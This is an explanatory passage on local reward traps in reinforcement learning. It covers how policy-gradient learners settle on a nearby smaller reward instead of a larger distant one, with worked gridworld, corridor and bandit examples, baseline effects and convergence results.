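# Local reward traps in reinforcement learning, and how guidance from a model can steer learning past them

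## What a local reward trap is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent changes its behaviour to get high numbers more often. A local reward trap is a failure in which the agent learns to collect a modest reward close at hand reliably but never learns to collect a larger one further off, even though the larger one is the better choice under the reward the designers specified.

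### Returns, values and the policy-gradient update

At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a cell of a grid, and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r and enters a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

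Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the size of the discounting effect with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also treat 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans as if it had about 20 steps left. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

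The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Each policy has its own value function, and the one that belongs to the best policy is the optimal value function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between the two is the advantage of the action:

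A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on a list of parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and after a trial the method shifts them as follows:

θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The bracket in the middle is the observed return minus a baseline b. The action becomes more probable if this difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. For example, if the return is 4 and the baseline is 1, the update raises the action's probability with a weight of 3. If the baseline were 6, the same return would lower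 it. The classic version of this rule is REINFORCE. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the name as an acronym for the parts of the formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility", where the offset is the baseline.

Subtracting a baseline b from the return leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this in one line. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero, and a baseline that multiplies those gradients contributes nothing on average. The proof requires b to depend only on the state, not on the action. The usual choice for b is the value function, and the return minus b is then, on average, the advantage. Any single update still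 depends on b.

### Three conditions

An outcome is a trap for a learner if it gives a positive return and the learner settles on it, even though another outcome has a higher return under the same reward and discount. The goal is the outcome with the highest discounted return.

The first two conditions concern the task, and anyone who can compute the optimal value function can check them before training starts. The third also concerns the learner, since a task may trap one algorithm and not another, or trap an algorithm only when it explores little. It also requires a test for whether a run has "settled". Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, trained agents on a slippery grid with a near exit that gives a reward of 0.25 and a far one that gives 1.0. They counted a run as trapped if its final policy reached the near exit more often than the far one over 1,000 test episodes.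 This is a sensible test of the third condition, but it doesn't test the second, because an exit with four times the reward can still be the worse choice if the way there is long or dangerous enough.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "trap" differently, to mean a state that does permanent damage. Once the agent enters it, its losses relative to the best policy grow in proportion to time, whatever it does next. The damage here isn't permanent, because the agent starts each episode afresh and could walk to the goal in any of them.

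### A pit that pays 5 and a goal that pays 10

The clearest small example comes from a teaching tool described in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026). An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal cell, with a reward of 10, is in the opposite corner. Two cells are walls and two are pits. Entering a pit or the goal cell ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The default reward for entering a pit is −10, but students can edit the rewards, and Jueng considered what happens when they change it to 5.

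The nearest pit lies four steps from the start and the goal cell eight. With γ = 0.95 it takes only a few lines to work out what each is worth. The last step of a path carries the final reward in place of the step cost, so the path to the goal cell incurs seven costs and then collects 10 with a discount of 0.95⁷:

0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.983 − 0.603 = 6.380

The path to the pit incurs three costs and then collects 5 with a discount of 0.95³:

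0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.287 − 0.285 = 4.002

So the best policy is to walk past the pit, and an agent that stops there loses more than a third of the possible return. Jueng's agent stopped there in all 10 runs. By Jueng's count, 100% of the training episodes ended in a pit, so the goal cell's reward had almost no chance of entering the agent's estimates.

The learner in this experiment used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a), one for each cell and move. It mostly takes the move with the highest estimate, but here it moved at random 30% of the time. The experiment shows that a trap can hold a standard learner on a task with 25 cells, but not how a policy-gradient method falls into one. Roughly, policy-gradient updates raise the probability of whichever actions have just led to reward, and the learner reaches the near reward first. Learners that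 use neural networks can also get trapped. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm built on neural networks, settled on a nearby exit with a reward of 0.1 and missed one with a reward of 1.0 at the far end of a hallway.

### A trap is not a badly written reward

How much would the pit have to pay before the agent was right to jump in? Call that reward R. The first three steps cost the same on both routes, so they drop out of the comparison. At the fourth step the agent either collects R or pays another 0.1 and walks on, and the two are equal when

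R = 0.95⁴ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774

Jueng found the same threshold numerically. Below it, the pit is a trap if the learner ends up there. Above it, the pit is the best outcome, so by the earlier definition it is the goal, even if the far corner is labelled as the goal.

Jueng also ran that case, with a pit reward of 20. The best policy then heads straight for the nearest pit, which gives the start a value of 16.86, and Q-learning found this policy in all 10 runs. If the designers wanted the agent in the far corner, they wrote the wrong reward, and the agent correctly maximized it. People often call this reward hacking. Someone who only watches the agent can't distinguish the two cases, because in both it walks into a pit every time. Jueng admits to first misreading the 5-point pit as reward hacking.

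The two cases need different fixes. With the pit at 20, a better learner only finds the pit more reliably, so the designers have to change the reward. With the pit at 5, the reward is fine and the learning has to improve. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the agent's behaviour with the best policy under the reward as written. This is easy with 25 cells but usually impossible for a task of realistic size, where nobody knows the best policy. Much of the research on traps therefore uses small tasks whose best policy is known.

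The discount factor γ is part of the written objective, just as the rewards are. If the rewards stay at 5 for the pit and 10 for the goal cell, the same equation makes the pit the better choice once γ falls below about 0.854. An agent with γ = 0.8 that jumps into the pit is therefore choosing correctly under its own objective. To tell whether an agent is trapped, we have to compare the discounted returns, not just the rewards of 5 and 10.

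### A trap is not merely a rare reward

Many hard tasks in reinforcement learning have no small reward that could trap the agent. One of the tasks in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) is an open grid of 120 by 120 cells, where a single cell, 40 steps from the start by the shortest path, gives a reward of 1 and all the others give zero. Every return is zero until the agent reaches that cell. A policy-gradient learner with a baseline of zero multiplies each gradient by that return, so its policy does not change. *Curious Explorer* (2021) reports a similar failure on two tasks of depth 20 with rewards only at the far end, where REINFORCE obtained no reward even with an added exploration strategy.

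A learner whose return stays at zero has clearly learned nothing. A trapped learner is harder to recognize because it has learned something, so its return rises and then levels off. Anyone who doesn't know the optimal return could mistake this for a successful run.

The goal in a trap task is often rare too, but the small reward can do harm of its own, as a fairly clean comparison on Jueng's grid shows. Q-learning with 30% random moves reached the best possible return within 600 episodes when the pits had their default reward of −10, but failed in every run of that length when the pits gave +5. The goal cell had the same position and reward in both cases, so the pits' positive reward, rather than the rarity of the goal, caused the failure.

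### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from earlier work on genetic algorithms, search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions (often strings of zeros and ones), score them, and breed new candidates from the better ones. Researchers hoped that short pieces that score well on average would combine into long strings that also score well. In 1987 David Goldberg gave the name "deception" to problems where the good short pieces, once combined, lead away from the best string. *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems* (2015) credits David Ackley with introducing "trap functions" the same year.

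A trap function's score depends only on the number of ones in a string. As ones are added, the score falls linearly from a peak at all zeros to a low point, then climbs to a higher peak at all ones. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* gives a four-bit example in which 0000 scores 3 and 1111 scores 4. If the low point is at three ones, the scores for zero to four ones are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4.

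The eight strings that begin with a zero have an average score of 1.5, while the eight that begin with a one average 1.125. Zeros have the same advantage at every other position, so a search that chooses each bit by its average score will select zeros everywhere and arrive at the string furthest from the best one. Comparing longer pieces also favors zeros. For example, strings that begin with 000 average 2.5, while those that begin with 111 average 2.

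Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, state conditions under which a function of this type is deceptive. The best string must score higher than the rival peak, but the rival peak and a string one bit away from it must together score more than the best string and a string one bit away from that. In the example, 3 + 2 exceeds 4 + 0. There is a further condition on the strings in between. A second peak is therefore not enough to make a function deceptive. *Improving genetic algorithms performance via deterministic population shrinkage* (2024) uses trap functions of two, three and four bits, and classes the two-bit one as not deceptive and the three-bit one as borderline. Likewise, a smaller reward near the start makes a trap possible, but whether a learner gets stuck depends on what surrounds that reward and on how the learner samples.

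In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) extended the idea of deception to agents that move through a space. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and scored each network by how close to the goal the robot finished. Dead ends that run towards the goal earn a good score, while the real route first leads away from it. Reaching the goal still earns the best score, so the dead ends meet the conditions for a trap. On the harder of two mazes, the search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. A search that ignored the score and selected networks at random succeeded in 4, which suggests that the score didn't help there.

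Lehman and Stanley also distinguished a plateau, where the score doesn't show which direction to search, from a deceptive score, which leads the search in the wrong direction. Their remedy, novelty search, ignored the score and rewarded robots for ending up where no earlier robot had. It solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, robots could earn the novelty reward by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search guided by the score.

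## How policy-gradient learning gets held at the smaller reward

On a small task the whole policy gradient fits on one line, which makes it fairly easy to see where learning can stall. Suppose the policy stores a number θ(s, a), called a preference, for each action in each state, and converts preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions b in that state. An action with a higher preference than its rivals gets a higher probability, and no probability ever reaches exactly zero. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope of the expected return V with respect to a single preference:

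∂V / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the fraction of time the policy spends in state s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. So an update barely reinforces even an excellent action if the agent rarely reaches the state or rarely picks the action there. The advantage A(s, a) can also mislead, because it is defined for an agent that follows its current policy after taking the action. The first step of the best route has a negative advantage if the agent would then fail to follow the rest of the route.

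### States the policy never visits

Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, describe a very simple task on which d(s) is zero where it matters. Five states, s₀ to s₄, form a ladder, and in each the agent can go left or right. The only reward is 1, for going right in s₄. The agent starts in s₀ with a policy that always goes left, so it never leaves s₀. (The policy here stores its probabilities directly, which allows a probability of exactly zero.)

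The return of this policy and its gradient are both zero, although going right everywhere is optimal. In s₄, going right has a large positive advantage, but the agent spends no time there, so the advantage gets a weight of zero. The agent spends all its time in s₀, where a step to the right gains nothing because the current policy goes straight back from s₁.

Strictly speaking, this is not yet a trap, since the agent receives no reward. It becomes one if going left in s₀, at the bottom of the ladder, gives a small reward, say 0.1. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, while climbing the ladder and collecting the reward in s₄ forever is worth 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9) = 6.56. But under the current policy, a step to the right only delays the small rewards by two steps, so it is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The gradient in s₀ now favors going left, and the states that could correct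 it still have no weight.

Koren and colleagues' "tightrope" task has the same structure but adds a danger on the way. A step right from the start leads to a state where going right again gives a reward of 1 and going left gives −10. The initial policy goes left everywhere, so the first step right appears to lead to a loss of 10, and an agent trained with policy gradient never takes it. If episodes are equally likely to start in any state, the agent does learn the route, but it has to learn to go right in the second state before going right in the first becomes attractive.

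These examples reflect a general weakness of policy gradient. Koren and colleagues show that it can converge to any policy that no single change of action would improve in the states the policy visits. An optimal policy meets this condition in every state, visited or not.

This suggests that starting episodes in every state could help. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the optimal policy if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which is called the coverage condition. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a separate preference for every action in every state, unlimited time, and a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is about 0.000016 for γ = 0.95. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether softmax policy gradient can fail without the coverage condition. They were concerned that a small d(s) acts as a small learning rate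 for everything the agent has to learn in s. On the ladder, Koren and colleagues found that policy gradient reached the optimal policy with uniform starting states, though its early progress was slow.

Coverage also comes in degrees, usually measured by the mismatch coefficient. This is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. Agarwal and colleagues showed, for policies that store probabilities directly, that a small gradient guarantees a good policy only if this coefficient is small. If all episodes start in one state and the best policy goes elsewhere, the coefficient is infinite, and a gradient near zero can't be used to judge how good the policy is.

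A softmax policy visits every reachable state now and then, but on a long chain that isn't enough to make learning practical. Agarwal and colleagues considered a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, one of which moves the agent forward, and a single reward at the far end. They found that if a policy gives every action some probability, but the forward action less than 1/4, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) when H is large enough. For H = 600 this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy falls short of the optimal return by at least 75. Such a gradient would be hard to distinguish from zero even when computed from the exact formula, and estimates from trials would in practice all be zero.

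The failure comes from following the gradient, however, rather than from the difficulty of the task. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve this chain in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with its length.

### Slow escape with exact gradients

Good coverage keeps d(s) from being too small, but the formula also includes the action's probability. Its effect is easiest to see in a task with a single state, where the agent picks one of a few actions, receives that action's fixed reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit, after the slot machine, and often call the actions "arms". The expected return is the average reward, V = Σ π(b) r(b).

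If θ(a) rises slightly, the probability of a rises at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of each other action b falls at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂V / ∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − V) = π(a) A(a)

An action's preference therefore grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses this to explain how a learner can get stuck on a mediocre action. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%. The average reward is then 0.861.

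| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.039 | 0.0367 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.761 | −0.0381 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the preference for the mediocre one grows about 26 times as fast because the policy picks it so much more often. The mediocre action's advantage is positive only because the third action's low reward pulls the average below 0.9. Without the third action, if the policy chose the best action with probability 0.01 and the mediocre one with probability 0.99, the average would be 0.901. The mediocre action would then have a slightly negative advantage, and the policy would begin to choose it less often.

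Near this policy, the best action gains on the mediocre one only if it is at least (0.9 − 0.1) / (2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 4 times as probable as the worst. The learner eventually reaches this ratio because it keeps making the worst action less probable. Until then, the best action also loses probability, which slows its later recovery.

Mei and Osband ran exact policy gradient on these rewards from the starting probabilities (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), so the learner began with a 94% chance of choosing the action worth only 0.1. The best and second-best actions both had large advantages at this point, 0.851 and 0.751. But the second-best was five times as probable as the best, so its preference grew more than four times as fast. The learner moved towards the second-best action first and needed over 7,000 iterations to escape it.

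Policy-gradient learning stays at the smaller reward longer when the two best rewards are closer. In a second experiment, Mei and Osband used rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, put nearly all the initial probability on the middle action, and measured how long the best action's preference took to overtake the middle action's. As Δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01, this time grew faster than in proportion to 1/Δ. A modified update that damps the contribution of below-average actions kept the growth close to proportional. But the delay matters less when Δ is small, since a learner stuck with Δ = 0.01 loses only 1% of the reward.

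In tasks with many steps, policy-gradient learning can stay at the smaller reward for a very long time. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of states in which the agent can either stop for an immediate reward of about 0.5 or continue for no immediate reward and a reward near 1 later. A third action gives about 0.5 and occasionally lets the agent continue. Continuing is always the best choice, but it yields more than stopping only if the agent also acts well in the states that follow. Until the agent has learned to do so, continuing has a negative advantage, and every update makes it less probable.

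The delays compound along the chain. By the time the agent behaves well in the states nearest the large reward, it has nearly stopped moving toward that reward from states further back, and the probability of doing so has to recover from a very low value in each of them. Li and colleagues showed that a state's learning time is at least roughly the learning time of the state two places nearer the reward, raised to the power 1.5. If the nearest states take 10⁴ updates, then, leaving constants aside, the states two, four and six places further back take at least about 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹³.

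The resulting theorem gives a lower bound on the number of updates that softmax policy gradient needs before its average shortfall over all states drops to 0.07:

(c₁ / η) × |S|^(2^(c₂ / (1 − γ)))

Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent on |S| grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The gradients are exact, episodes start in every state with equal probability, and the initial policy picks all actions equally often, so noise, poor coverage or an unlucky initial policy can't explain the delay.

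This is a worst case on a task designed to produce it, and its implications for ordinary tasks are unclear. Li and colleagues don't give values for the constants. The theorem also requires γ above 0.96, a step size below (1 − γ)²/5 and at least c₃/(1 − γ)⁶ states, where c₃ is another unspecified constant. Even at γ = 0.96, that minimum is about 244 million times c₃. But the theorem rules out any general guarantee that exact softmax policy gradient finds the larger reward in reasonable time, even with good coverage.

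### Commitment when the learner samples

Natural policy gradient removes both slowing factors from the update. It rescales the gradient so that, for a softmax policy, each preference moves in proportion to the action's advantage, however rare the state or the action. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this method comes within ε of the optimal return after at most 2 / ((1 − γ)² ε) updates, whatever the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 2,000 updates. Two widely used algorithms for training neural networks, TRPO and PPO, build on the same idea.

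But a real learner doesn't know the advantages. It tries an action, sees the reward, and updates. In a bandit, the sampled version of natural policy gradient changes only the preference of the action a that it has just tried:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

Dividing by π(a) compensates for how seldom the learner tries rare actions, so the update is right on average. But the sign of each update depends on whether the reward is above or below the baseline b. If b is below every reward, trying an action always makes it more probable, however bad it is. The learner is then more likely to try it again, which raises its probability further. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour.

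The demonstration used two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. When the learner tries the worthless action, subtracting the baseline from the reward gives 0 − (−1) = 1, so the update reinforces that action. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs got stuck on the worthless action, in order from the smallest step size to the largest. Rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline produce exactly the same updates, so runs can also get stuck on the smaller of two positive rewards.

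Whether such a run eventually recovers depends on how quickly the good action's probability falls while the learner keeps trying the bad one. If that probability starts at 1/2 and halves after each bad try, the chance of never trying the good action is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29, so more than a quarter of runs would stay stuck forever. If the probability falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of avoiding the good action for n tries is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, so every run eventually tries the good action.

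*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) made this into a general test. The test supposes that an algorithm samples the same action forever, and measures how fast the combined probability of all other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^κ after t tries, κ is the algorithm's committal rate for that action. An algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 when all rewards are positive. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially, and Mei and colleagues proved that it can settle permanently on any action.

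The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm that never updates its policy has a rate below 1 but doesn't find the best action. The analysis assumes that each action always gives the same reward.

### What a baseline does

The usual argument for a baseline is that it reduces the variance of the updates, or how widely they scatter around the true gradient. Chung and colleagues tested whether variance is what matters. For any policy, one can compute the baseline that gives the lowest variance. Because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, raising or lowering that baseline by the same amount increases the variance equally. If variance decided the outcome, the raised and lowered baselines should perform equally well.

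Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient on three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with less than a 1% probability of choosing the best action. When the baseline was set 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7. All 15 reached the best action when it was set 0.5 above, though sometimes more slowly. The minimum-variance baseline did worse than the raised one, and some of its runs also settled on the action worth 0.7.

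A theorem in the same paper confirms the last point. On a bandit of this kind, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a worse action, while a different baseline with a higher variance guarantees convergence to the best one. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below the second-best reward, here 0.7, and from then on each try of the second-best action makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this, because trying the best action then raises its probability, and trying any other action lowers that action's probability, which also raises the best action's. For ordinary policy gradient with two actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy converges in probability to the best action whatever the baseline, meaning that the chance that the best action's probability is short of 1 by any given amount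 goes to zero. In their experiments, though, a negative baseline could still keep the policy near the worse action for a long time.

A baseline between the two highest rewards is hard to choose, because the learner would have to know roughly the best action's reward. The value function is easier to estimate, since in a bandit it is the current policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with the value function as the baseline and a suitably controlled step size, sampled natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, and its expected shortfall shrinks like 1/t.

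The baseline helps by making the learner commit less aggressively, not by lowering the variance, which is unbounded with or without it. As the policy concentrates on a mediocre action, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so further tries hardly reinforce it. Other actions keep enough probability that the learner continues to try them. The proof uses the exact value of the current policy, which a practical learner has to estimate, and its extension to tasks with many states again requires that episodes can start in every state.

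The results for bandits, taken together, look like this:

| | Ordinary softmax policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Reaches the best action; shortfall shrinks like 1/t | Reaches the best action; shortfall shrinks exponentially |
| Sampled, no baseline | Reaches the best action in probability | May settle on a worse action for good |
| Sampled, value baseline | Reaches the best action in probability (proved for two actions) | Reaches the best action with probability 1; shortfall shrinks like 1/t |

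For tasks with several steps, the evidence comes from experiments and is less clear-cut. Chung and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1. After discounting with γ = 0.99, these are worth about 0.27, 0.54 and 0.87, so an agent that settles in an adjacent room is in a trap. In results averaged over 50 runs of natural policy gradient, policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to end up with lower returns. When the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, although the policies did not reach the optimum.

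Ordinary policy gradient on the same grid showed little difference between raised and lowered baselines. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the raised baselines kept the policy more random, but the returns were lower. On a smaller grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, ordinary policy gradient was more likely to find the far goal with a higher baseline, as expected. A high baseline therefore protects against early commitment, but if it is too high, the learner moves away from good actions too.

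Mei and colleagues proved that even a cleverer update can't be both fast and safe if it learns only from its own samples. Their theorem covers algorithms that commit to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action, and it assumes that trying the best action never lowers that action's probability. Such an algorithm either is certain to reach the best action but has a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or can sometimes converge faster but has some chance of ending at a worse action. Mei and colleagues see this as a reason popular algorithms based on natural policy gradient give such different results from one random seed to the next.

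The way around the theorem is to use outside information. With a baseline between the two highest rewards, natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast to the best action and not at all to the others, so it is both fast and certain to succeed. The learner's own samples don't seem to provide such a baseline quickly enough, though Mei and colleagues leave this question open. A model of the task might provide one.

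### A network that fits the wrong policy well

The analysis so far assumes a separate preference for each action in each state. A neural network instead computes its decisions from an internal representation shared across states, and this sharing can hold a learner at the smaller reward in another way. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the network fits its data as well as possible and the learner knows the exact return of each action.

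The example depends on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The agent first chooses between two branches, S and E. It then observes two of three features and has to reproduce their values, losing reward for errors. The representation has only two dimensions, so at least two features must overlap, and overlapping features interfere with each other when they appear together. On branch S, features 1 and 2 never appear together. On branch E, they appear together half the time, but features 2 and 3 never do. Before any penalty for errors, the reward is 0 on S and 0.5 on E.

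An agent that always chooses S is best served by a representation in which features 1 and 2 share a direction, since this causes no errors on S. Its return is 0. If it tried E with this representation, interference would cost it 1 on average, for a return of −0.5. So the agent correctly concludes that E is worse and stays with S. If it switched to E and refitted the representation, features 2 and 3 would share a direction instead, and it would earn 0.5 with the same two dimensions. (Adding 1 to both base rewards would make the smaller return positive without changing any of this.)

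Shi and colleagues proved that "always S" and "always E" are both stable, and that the initial policy determines which one the agent reaches. With these rewards, the dividing line is a probability of about 0.44 for E. An agent that starts by choosing E, the better branch, 43% of the time still drifts to S. Occasional visits to E don't help, because the fitting weights errors on each branch by how often the agent goes there. If E supplies 1% of the training data, an error of 0.5 there adds only 0.005 to the average error.

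When the part of the network that produces the actions can learn independently of the representation, the effect is narrower and occurs only for smaller advantages of E. In this family of tasks, it also requires more features than dimensions. In PPO experiments with networks of the same size, agents that initially favored different actions developed different patterns of interference and ranked the actions' returns in opposite order. Shi and colleagues also gave agents access to training states the agents had neglected, which reduced interference and raised returns. But returns rose even when the representation was frozen, so part of the gain must have had another cause. How often this kind of trap occurs in large networks is still unclear.

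### How convergence proofs and trapped runs fit together

Softmax policy gradient can get trapped despite proofs that it converges to the best policy, partly because a typical learner meets none of the proofs' conditions. The proofs assume starting states that cover the whole task, a separate preference for each action in each state, and either exact gradients or a simple bandit. A typical learner starts every episode in the same few states, uses a neural network and estimates its gradients from samples.

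The other part of the answer is time, which matters even when all the conditions hold. Mei and colleagues restate the standard guarantee for a bandit with exact gradients: after t updates with a step size of 2/5, the shortfall is at most

5 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. With three actions and a uniform start, c is at least 1/3, and 900 updates guarantee a shortfall below about 0.05. If the best action's probability dips to 0.01 along the way, the same guarantee takes a million updates, and if it dips to 0.001, a hundred million. This is an upper bound, so actual runs can be much faster. But the learner itself lowers c whenever it moves towards a mediocre action first, as it did in Mei and Osband's example.

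Exact softmax policy gradient with good coverage therefore always escapes the trap if it trains for long enough. If Mei and Osband had stopped their run after 5,000 iterations, the learner would still have been held near the action worth 0.9, even though the theorem applied to it. For sampled natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline, more training may not help, because some runs never try the best action again.

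## How trap tasks are built and how their pull is measured

To study traps, researchers need tasks in which a larger reward is the better choice but a learner is likely to find a smaller one first. These requirements conflict because moving the larger reward further away makes it harder to find but also lowers its discounted value. Beyond some distance, the smaller reward becomes the better choice.

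### A corridor with two rewards

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, with a trap worth 100 two steps to the left and a goal worth 1,000 forty steps to the right. Reaching either one ends the episode. With γ = 0.95 and discounting from the second step on, a reward collected on step n keeps a fraction 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ of its value. From the start, the trap is therefore worth

0.95 × 100 = 95

and the goal is worth

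0.95³⁹ × 1,000 ≈ 135

The best policy is to walk right, but the margin is narrow even though the goal's reward is ten times as large. The goal stays the better choice up to a distance of 46 steps, where it is worth 99 after discounting. At 47 steps it is worth 94, and the agent should go left. The discount matters just as much. With the goal at 40 steps, the two rewards have equal discounted value when γ³⁸ = 0.1, or γ ≈ 0.941, so lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.94 makes the smaller reward the better choice.

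If an untrained agent moves left or right with equal probability, its chance of reaching one end first is proportional to its distance from the other end. It therefore reaches the goal first with probability 2/42, or about 5%.

Even this figure overstates what the agent can learn about the goal at first. When the random walk reaches the goal first, it takes 587 steps on average, and by then discounting leaves practically nothing of the 1,000. Averaged over all episodes, the trap contributes about 55 to the random policy's return and the goal about 0.002. A step left from the start is worth 72 if random moves follow it, and a step right is worth 38, so even a learner with exact gradients first learns to go left.

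### Changing one part of the task at a time

The trap in this corridor ends the episode. If the agent could stay there and collect a reward r at every step, the discounted total would be r / (1 − 0.95) = 20r. A reward of 100 per step would be worth 2,000, and staying would be the better choice. A repeated reward of 5 matches the single reward of 100, and the goal is the better choice from the start state only if r is below about 7.1.

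A repeatable trap also allows more exploration than a terminal one, which ends the episode when the agent enters it. With a repeatable trap, an agent that keeps moving at random eventually reaches the goal, after 1,800 steps on average in this corridor. A time limit of, say, 100 steps restores most of the difficulty.

The starting state determines which parts of the task the agent sees. If each episode starts in a random cell of the corridor, the random walk reaches the goal first in half of all episodes instead of 2 in 42. The rewards and the best policy stay the same, but the learner now gets the coverage that the convergence theorems require.

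A designer can also put a barrier in front of the goal. *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022) uses a corridor of 2,000 states with a reward of 0.9 at one end, a reward of 1 at the other, and a penalty of −1 in the 21 states around the middle. An agent near the smaller reward has to cross almost the whole corridor for an extra 0.1. Even without the penalty, this is worthwhile only if γ²⁰⁰⁰ is greater than 0.9, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.99995. With the more usual γ = 0.99, an agent that starts near the smaller reward is right to take it. Jarboui and Akakzia call the 0.9 reward deceptive because they want the agent to care about the long run, which is also why they propose replacing the usual discounting.

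A barrier alone can also create the dead end. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) placed a wall between the agent and its target and subtracted a penalty at each step for the remaining distance. Walking straight ahead reduces the penalty until the agent reaches the wall, and going around the wall increases it at first, much as in Lehman and Stanley's maze. All returns in this task are negative, but if every episode has the same length, adding a large enough constant to each step's reward makes them positive without changing which policy is best.

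### Calibrating a reward the agent can collect repeatedly

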